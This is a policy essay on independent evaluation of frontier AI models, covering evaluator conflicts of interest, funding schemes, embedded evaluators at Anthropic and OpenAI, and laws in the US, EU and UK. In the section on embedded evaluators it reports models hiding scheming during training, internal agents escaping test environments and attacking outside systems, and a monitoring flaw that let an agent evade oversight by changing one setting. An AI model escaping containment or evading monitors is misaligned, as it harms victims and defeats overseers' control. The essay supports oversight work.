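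The critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism. Strong concern about AI risk could bias results by making evaluators too severe, whereas friendship with a developer's staff would tend to make them lenient. Suppose a worried evaluator flags 95% of dangerous models but also 40% of safe ones. If a regulator initially puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 10%, a fail from this evaluator raises it only to 21%, compared with 47% for the evaluator in the first example. A pass lowers it to 0.9%, compared with 2.4%. A regulator who suspects this bias should therefore give less weight to the evaluator's fails and more to its passes.

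Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify than financial ones, and say that more research is needed. They suggest that lawmakers, rather than evaluators, should decide which risks require an independent evaluation, and that evaluators should keep a record linking each finding to the evidence. They also want evaluators to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. (They have an interest of their own here, since two of the four run a programme for evaluating AI in everyday use.)

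### Four ways to choose and pay

Developers currently choose most of their evaluators, whether or not they pay them. The main alternatives are a common fund that assigns evaluators, government testing, and private regulators that compete under government licence.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Weak, because evaluators want repeat business | Strong, because the developer can hire specialists | Developers favour lenient evaluators |
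| Common fund assigns evaluators | Strong, if companies have no say in assignments | Limited by the small number of qualified evaluators | Companies influence the fund's administrators |
| Government tests | Free of developers' money but exposed to politics | Very uneven between countries | Political pressure, or staff who hope to work in industry |
| Licensed private regulators compete | Depends on what the government rewards | Potentially strong | Companies choose the most lenient regulator |

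The main objection to the first arrangement is that developers choose their evaluator. Making them pay is fair, since they profit from the models, and it need not give them any control. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they can't take a drug to a different agency. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

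If developers keep choosing their evaluators, a regulator can at least stop those evaluators from earning money from them in other ways. American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients since 2002. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise forbid AI evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under that rule, Apollo Research might have to choose between evaluating a developer and selling it monitoring products.

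Kalkar and colleagues prefer a common fund. Under their proposal, a law would require companies to pay in advance. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that met the technical requirements. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for finding more faults. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could block.

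This design has most of the features that worked in Gujarat, including central payment and independent checks. But it lets evaluators compete partly on price, which might encourage them to do less work. A fixed fee, as in Gujarat, would avoid that. The fund would be cheap by the industry's standards. If an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level cost $1 million, the bottom of their estimate, 20 audits a year with a fifth of them repeated would cost $24 million.

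There is less precedent for the fund than Kalkar and colleagues' examples suggest. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. The fees pay for the Board, but each company still hires its own auditor. They also cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund it, but the Oversight Board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

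The greatest practical difficulty is the shortage of evaluators. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risk and one has a conflict, the administrator has almost no choice. Companies would also know who was likely to examine them and could build relationships with those evaluators in advance. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, which should help eventually. Independent assignment also doesn't ensure that the evaluator examines the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

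A government tester does not need to win a developer's business, and could use classified information that a private firm could not see. Kalkar and colleagues mention its political weaknesses, including changes of government, funding restrictions and limits on salaries. The salary limits matter because AI companies are hiring the same people. Many countries also lack the capacity to test models themselves, so they have to trust another government's results. In a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

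Curi reported a less conventional suggestion from Elon Musk, that American and Chinese labs should review each other's models. Rival labs have the expertise, but they would also gain from delaying each other's releases and learning each other's secrets.

### When would competing private regulators be vigilant?

In a "regulatory market", the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company has to hire one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this in 2019, hoping that competition would produce better ways to detect unsafe AI. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out what would make the private regulators do a good job.

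In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a regulator that invests loses 1 for each company it oversees, before any government payment, and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even and catches no unsafe companies. Companies can see whether their regulator has invested before they decide whether to work safely, and some will work safely only if it has.

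The government can reward the regulators in two ways. With a bounty, it pays 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. With a "vigilant incentive", it pays 1.2 whether or not there is anything to catch, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The regulator's profit then depends on how companies behave:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: regulator invests | Bounty: doesn't invest | Vigilant: regulator invests | Vigilant: doesn't invest |
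|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has nobody to catch. With the vigilant incentive, a regulator profits from investing in quality if companies behave safely only under a good regulator, which is when good regulation makes a difference. This incentive does not guarantee constant vigilance, because if all companies have become safe, a regulator can save money by cutting its investment, and unsafe behaviour may return. In simulations, some regulators were therefore always of low quality.

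Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was equally good at detection. The government prevented more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the benefits of speed outweighed the risks. Private regulators stopped investing in many of those cases, so the market did better overall. But in the same model, over-regulation matters little once the potential harm to the public is large enough, so the argument for private regulators is weakest for catastrophic risks.

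The model also leaves out evaluator shopping, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to be favourable. In a real market, this could cancel out the government's incentive. The government could prevent it by assigning regulators to companies, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat, but the regulators would then no longer compete for customers.

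The vigilant incentive also requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only a fraction d of the misses, a regulator that didn't invest would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 1/d times the cost of good detection to make investing worthwhile. A government that discovered one miss in ten would have to pay more than ten times that cost. At the example's payment of 1.2, it would have to discover more than 83% of misses. Back-checks could reveal many ordinary failures, but for a rare catastrophic risk, the government might learn of a miss only when the disaster happened.

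## What do evaluators placed inside AI companies get to see and publish?

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company, with access to its internal systems, records and staff. By early December, a METR team was working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to four narrower pilots.

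### The pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would host evaluators whether or not its rivals did. He made the pledge in an essay calling on the industry to slow down, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei wanted evaluators at every frontier company to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, he promised "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

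Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise, because a company could keep it by letting an outsider test a model remotely for a week.

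### Why test a model before it is finished?

Most outside tests examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that this can be too late. As Charnock and colleagues explain the argument, a model's tendency to scheme can grow during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing out the reasoning behind it or learns to make that reasoning sound innocent. Evaluators who see only the released version may miss behaviour they could have detected halfway through training.

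The recent incidents provide a simpler argument because they happened inside companies during testing. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so even a good pre-release test would not have covered them. Anthropic later disclosed that its internal models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, NPR reported a similar incident at Meta.

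This is a strong case for testing earlier, but only part of it requires evaluators inside the company. A developer can let outsiders test unfinished versions through an API, as it does with finished ones. Apollo itself points out that this costs little and doesn't have to delay a release.

Working inside the company matters more for studying the systems around the model. When a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent could relabel its activity by changing one software setting and avoid monitoring entirely. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

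Nobody knows whether embedded evaluators would have prevented the incidents. Weak isolation of the test environments played a large part, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested isolation controls.

### How long they stay and who sets the questions

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei's pledge has no end date. OpenAI's pilots are shorter or cover less:

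- Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, or the alignment of their own successors.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that both sides intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.
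- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

A short visit may end before evaluators have what they need. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because companies keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and a permanent team at each of the largest banks.

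OpenAI chose the broad subjects of its pilots and left evaluators some freedom within them. In September it had published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One was its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Apollo's assignment follows this pattern. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will test:

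1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it in internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. If the worst behaviour arose in a different run, METR could miss it even if it did everything right. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

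### What they may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can still remove evidence. Amodei had proposed letting companies redact information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. For the assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic had the broader right to redact any non-public information.

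| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | On request, confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

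Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that an internal model behaved like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could not tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outside regulators would depend on OpenAI or the committee to pass them on.

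OpenAI's September principles also give a company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Security researchers often allow the same delay for software flaws, so that attackers can't exploit them before they're fixed. The delay makes less sense for a finding about how a model behaves, unless publishing it would help someone misuse the model.

### Why a reader needs to know what was withheld

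A report that lists no problems may be worthless if the evaluator has no right to disclose redactions, because readers can treat an omission as bad news only if they know there was something to withhold.

Suppose evaluators assess 1,000 companies, 100 of which have a serious hidden problem, and find the problem in 80 of them. Each company may delete any finding that relies on confidential information, and all 80 do. If the evaluators can't mention the deletions, all 1,000 reports contain no serious findings, and a reader should still put the risk of a serious problem at any one company at 10%.

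Now suppose the evaluators can state that a deletion affected their conclusions. Companies with no serious problem also delete important material sometimes, to protect trade secrets. If 180 of those 900 companies do so, the reader can tell the reports apart:

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report says that important material is missing | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Report says that nothing important is missing | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

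The notice is useful only if companies without a problem usually leave the important evidence in. If 720 of those 900 companies deleted it, the risk would be 10% with or without a notice.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is close to the heavy-redaction case because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. The notice alone is therefore weak evidence either way. But unlike the evaluators in the example, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and readers can learn from those to the extent that they trust METR's judgement.

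### Talking to staff

Employees often know things that nobody has written down, such as which monitor keeps failing or which test everyone considers too easy. Evaluators can also compare what employees tell them with the company's official account. But employees may accidentally reveal trade secrets, and a company has less control over a conversation than over a document.

OpenAI deals with this through attestation, in which the company formally confirms what an evaluator has heard. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A refusal would be a warning sign but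 not proof, because the engineer might be mistaken or the detail might be legitimately confidential.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it if OpenAI has to be brought in first.

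OpenAI has dismissed three researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers deny it. Whether or not the accusation is true, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements should explicitly preserve any legal right to blow the whistle, so that evaluators know they can still report a serious problem if the agreed channels fail.

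### Payment, conflicts of interest and disputes

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. METR refuses money from frontier developers. SecureBio, which Anthropic also names as one of its evaluators, has published principles for staying independent of the companies it assesses, according to *Five Things* (2026).

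Two of Anthropic's other choices of evaluator raise more doubt. Its third named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business group dedicated to Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic describes itself as one of Accenture's select strategic partners. About 30,000 Accenture staff are involved, and the two companies agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs products based on Claude.

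Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic. But the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out other significant business with the developer, and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic looks like such business. A regulator should give less weight to a favourable report from Accenture than to the same report from METR.

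Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its pilot looks a lot like contract work. By the usual definitions, that would make the pilot a second-party evaluation. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but regulators would learn less from it about whether to trust OpenAI.

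Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, although OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a tough critic. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which limit where evaluators can work afterwards. In American banking, some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

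If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or take its concerns directly to the committee. This is better than METR's March pilot at Anthropic, where METR's public report described no formal procedure. But every step is within OpenAI and its controlling foundation. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious concerns to go to a government body when the company's own procedures have failed.

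### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access to OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose based on the safety claims that matter most.

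That may be true, but Altman promised employee-like access, and employees can generally talk to their colleagues. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what its chief executive promised, but it has critics too. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

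Under every voluntary arrangement, embedded evaluators can inform a regulator but can't stop a release. The worry about their closeness to the companies is reasonable, though METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public.

### Why the companies limit access

Companies worry most about protecting their secrets. An evaluator in the office may overhear conversations or see work unrelated to the assessment. They may also learn how the company's engineers solve problems, which would be valuable to a competitor even without any documents. Some of this information could also help people misuse a model.

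Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep sensitive material on the company's own computers, and therefore to embed evaluators, who can then see more with less chance of a leak. It is a weaker reason to limit what they may see once they are inside. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company devices, logging what they do and checking what they take out of the building. With strong restrictions on later employment, evaluators might be less likely than ordinary staff to take secrets to a rival.

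Companies also face legal and reputational risks. A court might order an evaluator to hand over its records, just as a court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for evaluation can be harmed by the findings, while a rival that refuses avoids that harm. This disadvantage seems the best argument for requiring embedded evaluation of every frontier developer. It is a poor reason to restrict publication, because a major purpose of embedded evaluation is to reveal failures.

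### The first results

METR published its first findings from this deeper access on 5 November 2026. It had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give an early warning.

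The private report also revealed more uncertainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version, released in August, said AI had substantially sped up Anthropic's research, but by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

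The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was comfortably below two, when Anthropic could not rule out having passed that figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider testing the models through an API could not have noticed the difference.

METR's separate assessment of research speed was harder to check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but outsiders cannot see it. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and that evidence about risk should be public. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of Anthropic's arrangement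 in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI's pilots will take longer to produce results. Apollo's four months at the company run into 2027. It plans one report on what models are rewarded for in training and another on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable.

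## What do laws require, and what does a certificate do?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a frontier model to pass an outside test before release. Some existing rules set standards for evaluators that developers are free to ignore, while others require outside scrutiny but do not make release depend on the result.

| Rule | Status | Role of evaluation |
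|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how far outsiders helped to assess risk |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | The state designates expert evaluators, but nobody has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registry due by January 2029 | Only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law |
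| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Large developers must undergo a yearly audit |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Verification can support a company's case in court |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Framework finished by August 2026 | Developers may volunteer models for tests of hacking ability |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office can enforce since August 2026 | Signatories promise outside evaluation, with exceptions |
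| FRONTIER AI Act (US) | Introduced July 2026; still a bill in October | Very large developers would undergo assessment every six months |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Still a discussion draft in October 2026 | Federally licensed evaluators would audit frontier models twice a year |

### Disclosure in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish information about risk but not to hire an evaluator. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by stating that none were.

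Although the developer writes the summary, the admission is still useful because a regulator has less need to guess what a developer's silence about outside tests means. Illinois has adopted the same duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. On this view the law is a first step, and California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation. (Contributors and advisers to the work include a member of Transluce's staff and people who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

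### Licensing the evaluators

Two more California laws, both dated 9 September 2026, regulate the evaluators. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the developer's control.

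The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance over misleading reports or lapses in cyber security. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact sensitive details but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must post a prominent notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model. An earlier, more ambitious draft covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The final law covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

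AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell such an audit. From 1 January 2029, auditors must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. A draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could still treat a company leniently in the hope of being hired the following month.

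Designation gives a regulator some assurance about an evaluator's staff and conflicts of interest, but much less about how often the evaluator is right. SB 813 requires applicants to submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, but not their error rates. The agency could ask for error rates too, because the law's list of criteria is only a minimum. For example, applicants could test their methods on a mixture of ordinary models and models with planted faults, as Treutlein and colleagues did at Anthropic. The agency could then publish how many of each kind an applicant flagged, so that regulators could calculate a likelihood ratio.

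Other states are further behind. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would work. An Ohio bill to create voluntary licensing for them was introduced in December 2025 and had not passed by October, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field.

### Compulsory audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. The audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

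The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to a guide by Carahsoft, which supplies software to governments.

The audit checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. But the law does require the framework to cover certain topics. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cyber security, outside evaluation and the risks of using models inside the company. The Hugging Face attack showed why covering internal use is important.

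The fines are small. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and the fine for later violations is up to $3 million. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their second assurance level to cost at least $1 million. A developer that worried only about the fines would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though it might fear the publicity if the Attorney General took it to court.

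Two federal proposals would require assessments twice a year. Under the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, very large developers would hire IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce to check that they were reducing catastrophic risks. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that this draft would also override some state laws on AI and protect evaluators from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

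That protection would let an evaluator fail a model without fearing a lawsuit from a much richer developer. But an evaluator that carelessly passed a dangerous model would also owe nothing to the victims. If Congress adopts the protection, it should also provide for independent repeat tests, because the threat of a lawsuit would no longer encourage evaluators to be careful.

Illinois will designate federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and complying with those can count as complying with the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. So if a federal law also required audits, developers might not need two sets.

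### Voluntary tests in Washington

For now, federal testing of AI models is voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and that officials had completed the resulting framework by early August. The framework covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it provides no evidence about biological weapons or loss of control.

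The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the order's procedure. National security agencies build a classified benchmark. A model whose score reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order sets no public criteria for choosing these partners.

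The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers but depend on the government, so they could resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from their sponsors.

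Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because attackers could use them and developers could train for them. Concealing the fact that a test took place is harder to justify, because state regulators and customers can learn nothing about a model from this framework unless they know whether the developer took part.

### Outside evaluation in Europe, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do this themselves. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds outside evaluation. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

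Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test their models for systemic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. A developer can skip outside evaluation only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

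Both exceptions could cover many models. For the first, the developer initially judges whether its new model is as safe as an old one, which is the kind of claim an outside evaluator is supposed to check. Evaluators are scarce, so the second is easy to qualify for, especially if several developers release models at the same time.

The European AI Office can act without relying on the Code. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to a model through an API or to its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, 100 times the largest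 fine for a violation in Illinois.

### Britain declines to legislate

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the best government testers, but no law obliges developers to use it. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, including models whose weights anyone can download. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she contrasted more than £2 trillion of annual worldwide spending on AI with AISI's £80 million.

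Speaking on the BBC the next day, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. He argued that companies develop the most advanced models in the United States, followed by China, so one country cannot control them alone. He also said that a British law might lead those companies to withhold their models, which he called "counterproductive", according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). Britain would then lack tools it needs to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks.

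This is a better argument against slowing development than against testing. AISI already gets early access to recent models from leading developers, including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A law that made this access compulsory would require little more of the companies that cooperate now, and would stop them from withdrawing when they expected an embarrassing result. American developers also sell their models in the EU despite its stricter rules, but the EU is a much larger market, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain.

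*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats access to models, independent verification and a power to stop releases as separate gaps in British law. Reynolds's worry about losing models applies mainly to the power to stop releases. Parliament could provide for access and verification without giving anyone that power.

The refusal may not be final. The government wants an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has not ruled out acting before the talks end.

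### Should a model need approval?

Metreweli's comparison with medicine raises the question of what should happen after a test. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it based on trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the data to decide whether the company may proceed. A drug regulator can insist on good trials because it can refuse approval, and the trial data let it defend a refusal.

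The need for approval also makes companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator asks for stronger evidence than they would need to satisfy themselves. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application. The same should apply to frontier developers, since they depend on continually releasing new models.

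Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that help approval work for drugs, and find that frontier AI meets them less well:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that further training or new tools can change |
| Identifiable companies | Regulators know who is applying | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
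| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with known statistics | Harms that may be new and have no agreed probability |
| Visible testing | Registered trials involving many outsiders | Companies can test in private |
| Visible development | Hard to make and sell a drug secretly | Large training runs are detectable, but small changes may not be |

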